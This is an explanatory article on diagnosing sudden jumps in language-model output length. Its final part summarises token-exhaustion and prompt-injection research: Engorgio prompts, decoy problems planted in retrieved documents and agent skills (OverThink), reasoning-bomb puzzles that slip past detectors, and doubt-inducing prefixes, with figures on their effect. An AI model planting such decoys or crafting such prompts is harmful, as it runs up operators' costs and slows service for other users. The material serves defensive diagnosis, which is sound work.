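# Diagnosing a sudden jump in the length of a language model's output

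## How output length arises and how a jump is measured

Output length is the number of tokens a language model generates for one response. A token is a unit of text, often part of a word, that models read and write and that providers charge for. Companies that run a chatbot, coding assistant or report writer on a language model can log the output length of every response. This is useful because longer responses cost more and take longer to generate. Sometimes the average length jumps overnight, and the company needs to find the cause.

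The jump may have an ordinary explanation, such as the operator changing the model or a setting, or users asking for different things. Four other explanations are more worrying. In an attack, someone gets the model to follow planted text as an instruction against the operator's intent (prompt injection), or sends input designed to force very long output and so raise cost or delay (a token-exhaustion attack). Hallucination is fluent output that is false or that the material given to the model does not support. In a reasoning loop, the model repeats the same text or steps without getting closer to an answer. In prompt leakage, the output includes all or part of the system prompt, which is the set of standing instructions that an operator places before every user's message.

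### One token at a time

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, based on all the text so far (the system prompt, the user's message and whatever the model has already written). The serving software picks one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The response ends when the software picks the end-of-sequence token, which is one of the entries in the vocabulary. In *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, a survey of ways to slow neural networks down, Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) note that the model's own output therefore determines the number of steps, and that the computation needed rises in line with that number.

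Nobody sets the length of a response in advance. An instruction such as "answer in a hundred words" shifts the token probabilities at each step but does not enforce a word count. The only hard limit is the output cap, the number of generated tokens at which the serving software stops the response, even mid-sentence.

A little notation helps here. Let h₁, h₂, h₃ and so on be the probability of the end-of-sequence token at each step, given that the response has got that far. The chance that a response runs past n tokens is then

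(1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − hₙ).

If h were the same at every step, the average length would be 1/h. An average of 300 tokens would correspond to a stopping chance of 1 in 300, or 0.33%, and an average of 420 to 1 in 420, or 0.24%. In this simple case, lowering the stopping chance by about a tenth of a percentage point at each step makes the average response 40% longer. In real models, the stopping chance is close to zero in mid-sentence and high once the model has answered the question. Very different causes can produce the same symptom, since anything that lowers the stopping chance, or delays the point where it becomes high, lengthens the output.

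The software picks tokens partly at random, so the same prompt can give a short response on one run and a long one on the next. *BenchOverflow* (Feiglin, Hutnik and Lapid, 2026) used prompts written to draw out very long answers and found that lengths for a single prompt varied by more than 1,000 tokens between runs on some models. One long response is therefore weak evidence of a jump, which has to be measured from the distribution of lengths over thousands of responses.

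### What the logs contain

The logged output length can include reasoning tokens, so a two-line answer may be logged as several thousand tokens. Many current models generate these tokens first, to work towards an answer, and then generate the visible output that the user or calling program receives. According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide for developers, a model may generate from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens, depending on the problem's complexity. OpenAI does not show these tokens to the caller, but it bills them as output, and they take up room in the context window (the amount of text a model can handle at once). OpenRouter, a company that gives access to many providers' models, also counts and charges for reasoning tokens as output. Most of the reasoning models it offers return the reasoning text, but some, such as OpenAI's o-series, do not.

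Providers return token counts with each response. Anthropic's API includes a usage object with `input_tokens` and `output_tokens`. OpenAI's includes the same two fields and reports reasoning tokens separately in `output_tokens_details`. Subtracting the reasoning tokens from `output_tokens` gives the length of the visible output. The system prompt counts as input, so it adds nothing to output length unless the model repeats it.

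It is easy to misread a dashboard by confusing input with output. In *Making agentic token costs visible in production*, written for the monitoring company Datadog, Silva reports that token usage per request more than doubled in a year for the median customer, but this figure does not measure output length. Silva notes that input growth, from tool descriptions and conversation history sent with every call, is often the bigger driver of cost at scale.

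Operators who use several providers need one set of names for all these fields. The nearest thing to a standard comes from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that defines common formats for the records software keeps of its own operation. Its *Gen AI* defines `gen_ai.usage.output_tokens` for the total and `gen_ai.usage.reasoning.output_tokens` for the reasoning part, which the total should include. It also defines fields for the output cap, the stop reason, the model the caller requested, and the model that answered.

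This standard is young. OpenTelemetry's *Moved*, a notice on the project's site, directs readers to a new, separate repository for the generative AI conventions. Greptime (2026) noted that in May 2026 the conventions still had the status "Development", with no public date for a stable version, and that the field for reasoning tokens had only arrived with version 1.41. An unstable standard complicates diagnosis. If an operator upgrades its logging library and the new version adds reasoning tokens to a total that used to exclude them, the logged output length will jump even though the model's output has not changed.

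A second problem is that the logs may not include the text itself. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* (a span is the record of one operation, here one call to a model) labels token counts and stop reasons "Recommended". It labels the messages and system instructions only "Opt-In", with a reasonable warning that they may contain sensitive information. An operator who records only the recommended fields can therefore see that responses have grown longer but can't read them.

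The stop reason is the logged field that records whether a response ended by itself, hit the cap or stopped for some other reason. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* lists seven values for it. AWS's *MessageStopEvent* lists nine for Bedrock, Amazon's service for running models from several companies. An unofficial reference by the developer mixaill76 lists five for OpenAI's Chat Completions interface. The main values correspond as follows.

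| How the response ended | Anthropic | AWS | OpenAI, according to mixaill76 |
|---|---|---|---|
| By itself | `end_turn` | `end_turn` | `stop` |
| At a stop text chosen by the operator | `stop_sequence` | `stop_sequence` | `stop` |
| At the output cap | `max_tokens` | `max_tokens` | `length` |
| At the limit of the context window | `model_context_window_exceeded` | `model_context_window_exceeded` | none listed |
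| To call a tool | `tool_use` | `tool_use` | `tool_calls` |
| Through a refusal or a filter | `refusal` | `guardrail_intervened`, `content_filtered` | `content_filter` |

The filter in the last row is a program or second model that checks inputs or outputs and may block, change or flag them. OpenAI's newer Responses interface has a different layout. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* shows a sample response in which the model has told a joke and the `incomplete_details` field is empty.

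The row for the output cap matters most for studying a jump. When a response hits the cap, its logged length is only a lower bound on how long it would have been without the cap. Statisticians call such data censored. On a day with many capped responses, the mean length is therefore lower than it would have been if the model had kept writing.

Stop reasons also affect what counts as one response. A response that ends in a tool call is only part of a longer task. So is one that ends in `pause_turn`, which Anthropic returns when a series of tool calls on its own servers reaches a limit, ten rounds by default. Anthropic's sample code for truncated answers asks the model to continue where it left off, with up to three requests in all. With code like that, one very long text is logged as several responses of moderate size, and the mean length per response can stay level while the tokens per task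 rise.

Very short responses can also distort the mean output length. Anthropic describes a fault in which Claude returns an empty response of two or three tokens, typically after a tool result, because of how the calling program has arranged the messages. Many such responses make a service's mean artificially low, so it rises when a developer fixes the fault. Refusals can also add shortened responses to the data, because when a refusal interrupts a response partway, Anthropic still reports and bills the tokens up to that point.

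### Same mean, different distributions

A hypothetical service sends 50,000 responses a day, with an output cap of 8,000 tokens and a system prompt of 1,500 tokens. Short answers make up 80% of its responses and average 200 tokens, while reports make up the other 20% and average 700. The overall mean is 0.8 × 200 + 0.2 × 700 = 300 tokens. Overnight, the mean rises to 420, which adds 120 × 50,000 = 6 million tokens a day.

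The mean is the total number of tokens divided by the number of responses. It is the right figure for calculating the bill, but it doesn't show which responses the extra 6 million tokens came from. At one extreme, every response has become 40% longer, so that short answers now average 280 tokens and reports 980. At the other, nearly all responses are unchanged and a few have run to the cap. Each of those few uses about 7,700 more tokens than an average response would have, so about 780 of them, 1.6% of the day's traffic, are enough to produce the same mean of 420.

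Several other statistics separate the two cases. Half of the responses are no longer than the median, and 95% and 99% are no longer than the 95th and 99th percentiles. The cap-saturation rate is the share of responses that reach a given token limit, either the output cap or a lower threshold; Feiglin and colleagues use 1,000, 3,000 and 5,000 tokens. The values of these statistics depend on how lengths vary within each group. The table assumes a lognormal distribution, a hump with a long right-hand tail, for both short answers and reports, with standard deviations of 0.5 and 0.4 respectively on the logarithmic scale.

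| Statistic | Before the jump | Every response 40% longer | 780 responses run to the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 300 | 420 | 420 |
| Median | 210 | 290 | 210 |
| 95th percentile | 850 | 1,190 | 940 |
| 99th percentile | 1,250 | 1,750 | 8,000 |
| Share reaching 1,000 tokens | 2.8% | 8.2% | 4.3% |
| Share reaching the cap of 8,000 | 0% | 0% | 1.6% |

If all responses have grown, every percentile rises by the same 40% and no response comes near the cap. If a few responses have run on until they hit the cap, the median stays the same and the 99th percentile jumps to the cap. The saturation rate at 1,000 tokens is misleading here because it rises in both cases. It rises more when all responses grow, even though that case looks harmless, because many ordinary reports now exceed 1,000 tokens.

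All of these figures come from one curve, the cumulative distribution. For each length x it gives F(x), the share of responses with at most x tokens. The median is the length at which the curve reaches 50%, and the 99th percentile the length at which it reaches 99%. The saturation rate at a threshold is whatever share the curve has still to cover just below it. Even the mean is in there:

mean = (1 − F(0)) + (1 − F(1)) + (1 − F(2)) + … up to the cap,

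because a response of 300 tokens counts once in each of the first 300 terms. The mean is thus the area above the curve, and a rise of 120 tokens is an area of 120 between the old curve and the new one. That area can have any shape. With uniform lengthening it is a thick band over lengths of a few hundred tokens. With runaway responses most of it is a strip only 1.6 percentage points high that stretches for thousands of tokens to the cap. A single number cannot tell the band from the strip, but a plot of the two curves can.

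Percentiles can also understate a jump. Suppose that only 250 responses, or 0.5% of the total, hit the cap. The mean rises from 300 to about 338, but the 99th percentile rises only from 1,250 to roughly 1,400, because the runaway responses are all in the longest 1%, above that percentile. The saturation rate at the cap rises from zero to 0.5%, which is hard to miss.

How an operator stores the counts limits which of these statistics it can calculate later. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative AI metrics* defines a token usage histogram with bucket boundaries that include 256, 1,024, 4,096 and 16,384 tokens. Responses of 300 and 420 tokens fall into the same bucket. A response of 5,000 tokens, which may have ended by itself, falls into another bucket along with one that hit the cap of 8,000. Any median or 99th percentile calculated from these buckets is an interpolation and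 may be inaccurate. To calculate the figures in the table, an operator has to keep the exact count and stop reason for each response.

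## A changed model, setting or request as the cause

When output length jumps overnight, an operator has good reason to first suspect a change in the model, settings or requests, because such changes are common. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and has since released Opus 4.7, 4.8, 5 and 5.5, so an operator that always runs the newest Opus has switched models four times in eight months. Operators also edit prompts and settings between releases, and users change what they ask for. *A Year in LLM Serving* (Nixon, Durbin et al., 2026) analysed 6.12 billion requests to a commercial platform between April 2025 and April 2026. In that period, the median output fell from a few hundred tokens to under one hundred, and new models displaced the most popular ones.

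There appears to be no published count of what causes jumps in production, so this argument rests on how often things change, not on how often each change causes a jump. Another reason to suspect an ordinary change is that it can act on every response at once, so its effect on each one can be small. In the hypothetical service, 40% more text in every response accounts for the whole rise of 120 tokens in the mean, with 64 coming from short answers and 56 from reports. No single response would look odd, since a typical short answer would gain only a few sentences.

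A changed model, setting or request is easy to check for. A deployment log gives the time of each change, and the operator can compare those times with the start of the jump before reading any responses.

### How each change alters length

A new model version can be wordier than the old one, but the effect depends on the request. Anthropic's launch post, *Claude Opus 4.7*, says that Opus 4.7 thinks more than Opus 4.6 at higher effort levels and so produces more output tokens, particularly late in long tasks with tools, although token usage improved in the company's own coding evaluation. In *Opus 4.7's New Tokenizer*, Summerville compared over a million requests from OpenRouter customers who had switched from Opus 4.6 to 4.7. The median response became 62% shorter for prompts under 2,000 tokens, but 13% to 30% longer for prompts over 10,000 tokens.

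Summerville had to measure those lengths with a separate counter because Opus 4.7 also has a new tokenizer, the component that divides text into tokens. A new tokenizer can raise the logged output length even when the text hasn't changed. Anthropic put the increase at up to 35% for the same input. In *Claude Token Counter, now with model comparisons*, Willison ran Opus 4.7's system prompt through both tokenizers and, according to Summerville, got about 46% more tokens with the new one. Summerville also compared Anthropic's counts with those from OpenRouter's counter, which treats every four ordinary characters as one token for all models. He estimated an increase of 32% to 45% on prompts and saw the same inflation on responses.

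The two effects multiply. For prompts of 2,000 to 10,000 tokens, the median response became only 4% longer by OpenRouter's counter, but the tokenizer added about 42% to the prompts' token count. If responses inflate as much as prompts do, the logged length rises by about 1.04 × 1.42 − 1 = 48%, nearly all of it from the tokenizer. Summerville cautions that a change in wording or formatting can also shift the ratio. An operator that logs characters as well as tokens can spot this quickly, because the character count will hardly change.

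Reasoning effort is a setting that controls how much a model thinks before and during its answer. If a request leaves it out, the provider's default applies, and that default can change with the model. Anthropic's *Migration guide* warns that requests without a `thinking` field ran without thinking on Opus 4.8 but run with it on Opus 5, so the same code can produce far more output tokens that the user never sees. Visible responses are also longer on Opus 5, and lowering the effort doesn't reliably shorten them.

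The effect of switching to Opus 5.5 on output length is harder to predict. According to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, the default effort went down from high to medium, but the model tends to think more than Opus 5 at any given level. If an operator never sets the effort, these changes push the length in opposite directions. Opus 5.5 also returns the short notes it writes between tool calls as thinking instead of ordinary text, so the visible output can shrink while the total stays the same.

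An edit to the system prompt can lengthen every response. An unedited prompt can also have a different effect under a new model. Anthropic says that Opus 4.7 takes instructions literally where earlier models interpreted them loosely or skipped parts. An old line such as "cover every option in detail", which the previous model only partly followed, may suddenly take full effect. For Opus 5, Anthropic advises operators to delete old instructions that tell the model to double-check its work, because it already does so unprompted and the instruction makes it check too much.

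A broken stop condition leaves the answer itself unchanged but lets unwanted text follow it. Some operators set the serving software to end a response at a chosen string, such as a closing tag. If a prompt edit leads the model to write the tag differently, the software finds no match, and the response continues until the model ends it or it reaches the token cap. Operators who run models on their own servers can also configure the wrong end-of-sequence token, so the software ignores the right one and keeps generating. In both cases, the share of responses with the stop reason `stop_sequence` or `end_turn` should fall, and the share with `max_tokens` should rise.

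Raising the output cap leaves the token probabilities alone. It lengthens only the responses that the old cap used to cut off. If the cap rises from C to D, each of those responses can gain at most D − C tokens, so the mean can rise by at most

(share of responses that hit the old cap) × (D − C).

Suppose the hypothetical service had raised its cap from 8,000 to 16,000 tokens on the night of the jump. For this to explain a rise of 120 tokens in the mean, at least 120 / 8,000 = 1.5% of responses would have had to hit the old cap. None did, so the operator can rule out the higher cap as the cause. A higher cap can still coincide with the real cause. Anthropic recommends a cap of at least 64,000 tokens for Opus 5 at its two highest effort levels, so an operator following this advice may change the cap and the effort in the same deployment.

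### Anthropic's post-mortem of April 2026

The best-documented case of ordinary changes causing confusion involved the quality of output rather than its length. For weeks in March and April 2026, users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, was giving worse answers. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes in the software around the models. The changes affected Claude Code, the Claude Agent SDK and Claude Cowork, but not the API.

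| Began | Change | Ended | Models | Sessions affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 March | Default effort of medium instead of high | 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Those that kept the default |
| 26 March | Bug that deleted old reasoning on every turn | 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Those that had been idle for over an hour |
| 16 April | Length limit in the system prompt | 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | Those with the new system prompt |

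Anthropic lowered the default effort because Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that the interface seemed frozen. In its tests, medium effort made the model slightly less intelligent and much faster. Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent, but most kept the default even after Anthropic made the setting more prominent. The company now calls the change "the wrong tradeoff".

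The bug came from a change meant to make resuming an old session cheaper. Claude's reasoning normally stays in the conversation history, so the model has a record of why it made each edit. Anthropic meant to delete the older reasoning once, when a user came back after more than an hour. Instead, the software deleted it on every turn for the rest of the session. Claude kept working with less and less record of its reasons, and users saw forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools.

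To curb the verbosity of Opus 4.7, Anthropic added a line to the system prompt that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100 words, unless the task required more. Several weeks of testing had shown no loss of quality. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the prompt one by one and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the limit. A 3% drop on one evaluation is modest evidence, and Anthropic says the line hurt coding quality in combination with other prompt changes.

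Because the changes reached different sessions on different dates, the complaints together looked like one broad but inconsistent decline. The first two changes overlapped for twelve days, and none of the three was active from 10 to 16 April. A user who complained on 1 April could have been affected by the lower effort, the bug, both or neither. Anthropic began investigating in early March but at first had trouble distinguishing the reports from normal variation in user feedback.

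The company could not at first reproduce the problems through its own use of Claude Code or its evaluations. The bug appeared only in sessions that had gone idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to find. One was an internal test of how the server queued messages. The other changed how Claude Code displayed thinking, which also suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tested the public version. The faulty code had passed human and automated reviews and several kinds of test, and finding the cause took over a week.

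Idle sessions, which Anthropic calls a corner case, may be routine for heavy users. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Willison (2026) counted 11 idle sessions on his computer and estimated that he spends more time prompting in old sessions than in new ones. A fault that seems rare to a product's testers can affect much of the work of its most active users.

Anthropic believes the bug also explains why some users hit their usage limits faster than expected. Claude's API caches input it has already processed, and follow-up requests that begin with the same text are cheaper. The bug changed that text by deleting earlier reasoning on every turn, so requests missed the cache and the API had to process the input again. Opus 4.6 costs $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, and Summerville gives the discount for cached input as 90%. At those prices, 100,000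 tokens of history cost 5 cents from the cache and 50 cents without it. The 45-cent difference would pay for 18,000 output tokens, so consumption can rise steeply without any response getting longer.

All three changes were attempts to save time or tokens, so undoing them could make output longer. For instance, sessions on the default setting returned to high effort after 7 April. An operator in Anthropic's position might well see output length jump on the day of a fix.

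One deployment can make several changes that affect output length. A Claude Code user who moved to Opus 4.7 at its launch on 16 April got a more verbose model, a tokenizer that produces more tokens for the same text, a higher default effort and a new length limit in the system prompt. The first three raise the logged length and the last lowers it. Replaying requests with one change undone at a time could show how much each contributed, which the date alone can't.

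Some outsiders found signs of trouble in their own records. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) describes Stella Laurenzo's audit of 6,852 session files, which found a measurable decline in the depth of Claude's reasoning. The article notes that the post-mortem does not confirm all of her claims. It also cites a Reddit user who said the verbosity instructions were still in the system prompt after Anthropic had announced their removal. If that is right, the date a change log gives for a fix may be wrong and needs checking.

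### Users who ask for longer things

Sometimes output gets longer because users ask for more, even though the operator has changed nothing. A shift from short questions to requests for reports raises the mean length even if responses to neither kind of request get longer. A small number of requests with an enormous scope can also raise it. Feiglin and colleagues studied such requests in detail, compiling more than 300 prompts for each of nine kinds, none with hidden instructions or tricks to get around a model's rules.

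| Kind of request | Example | Effect on length |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit forced length | 1,200 trivia questions in one response | Often reaches 5,000 tokens |
| Tokenizer stress | The numbers from 1 to 10,000 in words | Often reaches 5,000 tokens |
| Quotation | The full text of Thomas Paine's *Common Sense* | Long right-hand tail |
| Infinite generation | A poem that never ends | Long right-hand tail |
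| Recursive details | Twenty literary works with three interpretations of each | Long right-hand tail |
| Change of form | The United Nations Charter as a musical score | Moderate increase |
| Implicit large enumeration | Every integer that fits in 32 bits | Moderate increase |
| Roleplay simulation | A shipwreck story in many parts | Moderate increase |
| Stepwise explanation | The sum of the integers from 1 to 1,000,000, one addition at a time | Moderate increase |

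The researchers ran 100 prompts of each kind four times on nine models, with a limit of 5,000 new tokens per response. Three models were commercial (GPT-5, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash), and six were small, with 3 to 9 billion parameters. For comparison, they also ran 100 ordinary prompts from OASST2, a public collection of conversations with assistants. All nine models wrote longer responses to the demanding requests than to the ordinary ones. Responses reached the 5,000-token limit most often when prompts asked for an explicit length or stressed the tokenizer.

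Feiglin and colleagues report low saturation for ordinary prompts at all three of their thresholds, including 1,000 tokens, but this can't be true of every model. GPT-5 averaged 1,933 tokens on the ordinary prompts with a maximum of 5,000, so at least 23% of its responses must have exceeded 1,000. The length at which a response becomes suspicious therefore depends on the model. An operator should set thresholds from its own past traffic rather than borrow these figures, also because all of these models date from 2025 or earlier.

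Several models refused a request and then wrote thousands of tokens of explanation or partial work anyway. But when the request was for an impossibly large list, the models refused 45% to 93% of the time, and those refusals were often under 1,000 tokens.

The researchers also tested a one-sentence reminder to be concise, which they added to each user prompt. On ordinary prompts, it cut the mean length from 310 tokens to 112 for Claude Sonnet and from 647 to 51 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-5's mean fell only from 1,933 to 1,365, perhaps because its count includes reasoning tokens. The reminder also shortened most runaway responses, but it had less effect on tokenizer stress. A language model acting as judge rated 90.2% of Claude Sonnet's answers fully correct without the reminder and 76.8% with it. Gemini's share fell from 93.2% to 54.8%, while GPT-5's stayed about level.

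In the same figures, Claude Sonnet's average without the reminder was nearly three times its average with it. An operator who removes "be concise" while tidying a system prompt could therefore cause a jump much larger than 40%, although a line in a system prompt may not have quite the same effect as one in the user's message.

On a service with business customers, a change in requests can be as sudden as a deployment. *ServeGen* (2025), a study of billions of requests to a large cloud provider, attributes most changes in length distributions over time to several top clients, while most clients stay stable. One large customer that rewrites its prompts can raise the average output length for the whole service overnight, and that change won't appear in the operator's deployment log.

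### The predicted pattern and where it fails

A jump caused by an operator's own change should begin at a deployment. If the change affects all responses roughly equally, as a new tokenizer does, every length percentile should rise by a similar proportion, and few or no responses should reach the length cap. A changed default effort setting should mainly affect the number of reasoning tokens. A broken stop condition, a raised cap or a handful of huge requests can put most of the extra tokens in the longest responses, so a long tail doesn't rule out an ordinary cause.

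The more often the operator deploys, the weaker the evidence from timing. With one deployment a week, a jump from an unrelated cause has a one in seven chance of falling within a day after a deployment. With daily deployments, every jump falls within a day after one, so the timing is almost no evidence that the deployment caused it.

A gradual rollout makes the start of the increase harder to see. If the hypothetical service moves another 10% of its traffic to a wordier model each day, the mean rises by 12 tokens a day for ten days, which looks more like a slow drift in what users want than like a deployment. If the logs record which version answered each request, the operator can compare the two versions on the same day and will see, from the first day, that the new one averages 420 tokens and the old one 300. The comparison is fair only if the service assigns requests to versions at random.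 If large customers get the new version first, the two groups of requests would differ whichever version answered them.

Providers can also change a model without the operator deploying anything. Some model names are aliases that always point to the latest version. The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT update improves response style and quality* (2026) describes an update to GPT-5.2 Instant on 10 February 2026, which developers could access as `gpt-5.2-chat-latest`. OpenAI announced that update, but an operator using the alias would have found no record of it in its own deployment log.

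Other changes are not announced. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the single letter "x" every hour to 189 endpoints (addresses at which a provider serves a particular model) and recorded the probabilities of the first output token. A sudden, lasting shift in those probabilities suggests something has changed. In just over four months they found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them on open-weight models, whose parameters are public and which users might expect to stay fixed. They found none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. They also asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. Two did not reply and two would not share details, though one of those two, Nebius AI, said it makes changes regularly.

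The rate is 0.86 suspected changes per endpoint per year, or a chance of about 0.24% on any given night. An unannounced change is therefore a possible cause of a single unexplained jump, but not the obvious first guess. The true rate of changes that affect length could be lower, because Chauvin and colleagues did not measure output length and some of their 37 changes may have had no effect on it. It could also be higher, because their test could miss a change to the bias towards the end-of-sequence token. A provider could adjust that bias, for example to shorten responses at busy times, without changing the first token's probabilities. The researchers consider such adjustments rare.

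*Evaluation Blindness* (2026) points out that ordinary error monitoring won't catch an unannounced change, because the requests still succeed. An operator can detect such a change by sending the same small set of prompts every day and recording the length of the responses. If those responses get longer on the night of the jump and the operator's own prompt and settings haven't changed, the provider probably changed something.

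## Prompt injection and token-exhaustion attacks as the cause

A small number of hostile requests can raise the average response length as much as a deployment that lengthens every response. In the hypothetical service, 780 responses a day at the cap, or 1.6% of the traffic, would explain the whole jump. One person with one account could cause them by sending a request every 111 seconds, and nothing would appear in the deployment log.

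### Redirecting a model and exhausting it

Prompt injection and token-exhaustion attacks differ in the attacker's aim. In a prompt injection, the attacker may want the model to advertise a product, reveal data or call a tool, and the response may become longer or shorter as a side effect. In a token-exhaustion attack, the attacker aims to make the output long, and the answer can still be correct.

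In a direct injection, the user types the planted instruction. In an indirect one, the attacker puts it in a web page, email or other document that the application later retrieves while answering someone else. In that case, the person who receives the long response has done nothing wrong, and neither their account nor their question looks unusual.

An attacker can exhaust tokens with or without an injection. The enormous requests that Feiglin and colleagues collected contain no injection. They have the same effect whether they come from a careless user or someone trying to run up the operator's bill, and the text doesn't show which.

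An injection that lengthens output only as a side effect usually has to reach many more responses to cause the same jump. Suppose a planted instruction turns an average response of 300 tokens into an advertisement of 1,500. Each affected response adds 1,200 tokens, so the jump of 6 million tokens requires 5,000 affected responses, or 10% of the day's traffic. One user is unlikely to affect that many, but an instruction planted in a document that the service retrieves constantly could.

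OWASP, a foundation that publishes lists of common software security risks, has separate entries for prompt injection (LLM01) and unbounded consumption (LLM10) in its 2025 list for language model applications. Feiglin and colleagues summarise LLM10 as excessive or uncontrolled use of a model that makes a service slow or unavailable. They also point to LLM06, excessive agency, for agents (models that carry out tasks by calling tools) whose loops turn into runaway computation. A planted document that makes a model reason for thousands of extra tokens falls under both LLM01 and LLM10.

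The motive for an attack depends on who pays for the tokens. An attacker who pays for each token would mostly run up their own bill. On a free or flat-rate service, the operator bears the cost, and *ReasoningBomb* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker with several such accounts. With an indirect injection, the attacker may not need an account.

### Delaying the end of the response

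An attacker can force long output by keeping the model from generating the end-of-sequence token. *An Engorgio Prompt Makes Large Language Model Babble on* (2024) introduced an automated search for prompts that make this token improbable. The search needs access to the model's internals, so it works best on models that an attacker can download. In the paper's tests, the prompts made output roughly 2 to 13 times longer and typically used over 90% of the output limit. Finding a prompt for LLaMA-7B took about 165 seconds on one H100 processor, and an attacker could then reuse it. Prompts made for a base model also made the output of its fine-tuned versions 1.5 to 2.5 times longer.

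Delaying the end-of-sequence token is difficult because the chance of stopping has to stay low at every step. If that chance were the same at every step, it would have to fall from 1 in 300 to about 1 in 76,000 for nine out of ten responses to reach 8,000 tokens. Gu and colleagues note that prompts designed to delay the token lose their effect on it as the output grows. A later method, LoopLLM, pushes the model into repetition instead. In one comparison, its outputs reached over 90% of the length cap, while those from methods that delay the token reached about 20%.

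The Engorgio results are now mostly of historical interest. The prompts targeted models such as GPT2-large and the first LLaMA, and consist of unrelated words that no normal user would type. When Liu and colleagues tried the method on ten newer models without access to their internals, responses averaged only 283 to 731 tokens, depending on the prompt length. An input check that combined a test for improbable text with a second model as judge flagged every Engorgio prompt.

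An attacker can sometimes find prompts that cause very long output without access to the model's internals. *Prompt-Induced Over-Generation as Denial-of-Service* (Manu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes two methods that search for short prompts of this kind using only the model's responses. The first tried sequences of three to seven English-like tokens, kept those that produced the longest output, and recombined them. On Phi-3, a small model from Microsoft, the output averaged 1.39 times the size of the context window. The second method, which trained a small network to write the prompts, reached 2.70 times, and 46% of its trials ran until they used up the token budget. Both methods were tested on text completion, and the first method's prompt was the model's entire input. A deployed chatbot also has a system prompt and has usually been trained in how to end a turn, so it may stop sooner.

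### Decoys and puzzles that absorb reasoning

An attacker can also lengthen a reasoning model's output by giving it a problem that takes many tokens to solve. In *OverThink*, Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025) planted a decoy problem in text that a model retrieves to answer a user's question, along with a plausible reason to solve it, such as a tiny change to the answer that depends on the decoy's solution. The user still gets a normal answer, and the operator pays for the extra reasoning.

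An easier problem can be a better decoy than a harder one. Three reasoning models used an average of 21,080 reasoning tokens on a Sudoku, but only 8,923 on problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. Kumar and colleagues suggest that a model backtracks more when a task has many small steps that it can check. For most tests, they used a Markov decision process as the decoy, which requires the model to calculate the value of a series of choices.

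The clearest results come from OpenAI's o1. The researchers gave it 100 questions from FreshQA, each with a long article, and 100 from SQuAD, each with a short passage.

| Average tokens on o1 | FreshQA, normal | FreshQA, attacked | SQuAD, normal | SQuAD, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 570 | 7,150 | 160 | 7,440 |
| Visible answer | 70 | 70 | 30 | 40 |

Reasoning grew 13 times longer on FreshQA and 46 times longer on SQuAD, while the visible answers hardly changed and accuracy did not fall on either dataset. The attack added a similar number of tokens on each, about 6,600 on FreshQA and 7,300 on SQuAD. The factor is larger for SQuAD mostly because normal reasoning on that dataset is shorter. The often-cited slowdowns of 18 and 46 times come from an earlier version of the paper.

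The o1 figures are also dated, but newer models remain vulnerable. Under attack, GPT-5's reasoning tokens on FreshQA rose from 560 to 3,610. Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, used 3,900 tokens under attack, compared with 1,710 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Kumar and colleagues conclude that newer generations are more vulnerable. That holds for the models they compare, but the trend is not steady, because o1 is older than all of them and used more tokens under attack than any of them.

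Coding agents responded differently to decoys, which the researchers planted in code, README files (a project's introductory notes) and skills (instruction files that an agent loads for a particular kind of task). With a poisoned skill, OpenCode running Kimi K2.6 went from 722 to 9,175 reasoning tokens. Claude Code running Sonnet 4.5 added only about 400 reasoning tokens, but its output tokens rose from 2,495 to 10,545. Agents often wrote extra files to solve the decoy, so an operator who looks only at reasoning tokens could miss most of the increase. All the finished programs still passed their tests.

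An attacker can also send the model a puzzle directly. Liu and colleagues trained a language model to write short puzzles that cause very long reasoning, and tested them on seven open models and three commercial ones (Claude 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 3). The most effective set of puzzles, at about 181 tokens each, produced responses averaging 18,759 tokens. The figure ranged from 2,689 on Kimi-K2 to 30,924 on MiniMax-M2. Responses to ordinary competition questions from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination averaged 11,926 tokens, so legitimate users asking hard maths questions could produce a similar pattern.

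The tested detectors missed nearly all of these puzzles. The input check missed 99.8%, a judge model that read the first 2,000 tokens of each response missed 98.7%, and the two together missed 98.4%. Liu and colleagues tested only one target model, Qwen3-32B. Still, a clean result from such a detector is weak evidence that no attack took place, since the puzzles read like ordinary questions.

A few such requests can slow a service down for everyone. In a simulation of a server that handled one request at a time, with a cap of 32,000 tokens, puzzles took 20.7% of the computing time when they made up 1% of requests. When they made up 10%, they took 64.3%, and the server completed about half as many ordinary requests per minute. Real servers handle many requests at once, so these percentages may not apply to them.

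Miao, Cao and colleagues' *Chatter Attack* (2026) describes an optimised 20-token prefix that makes a reasoning model begin its response with a phrase of doubt and then keep reconsidering its answer. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the average response of a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model became 31.5 times as long, growing from 424 to 13,346 tokens. Responses became 3.3 times as long on QwQ-32b and 7.8 times as long on gpt-oss-20b. Unlike Kumar and colleagues' decoys, the prefix also made the answers worse. The DeepSeek model's accuracy fell from 99.4% to 70.4%, mainly because many responses used up their token budget before giving a valid answer. The researchers say the method works less well on chat models that don't write out their reasoning.

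### Chained tool calls

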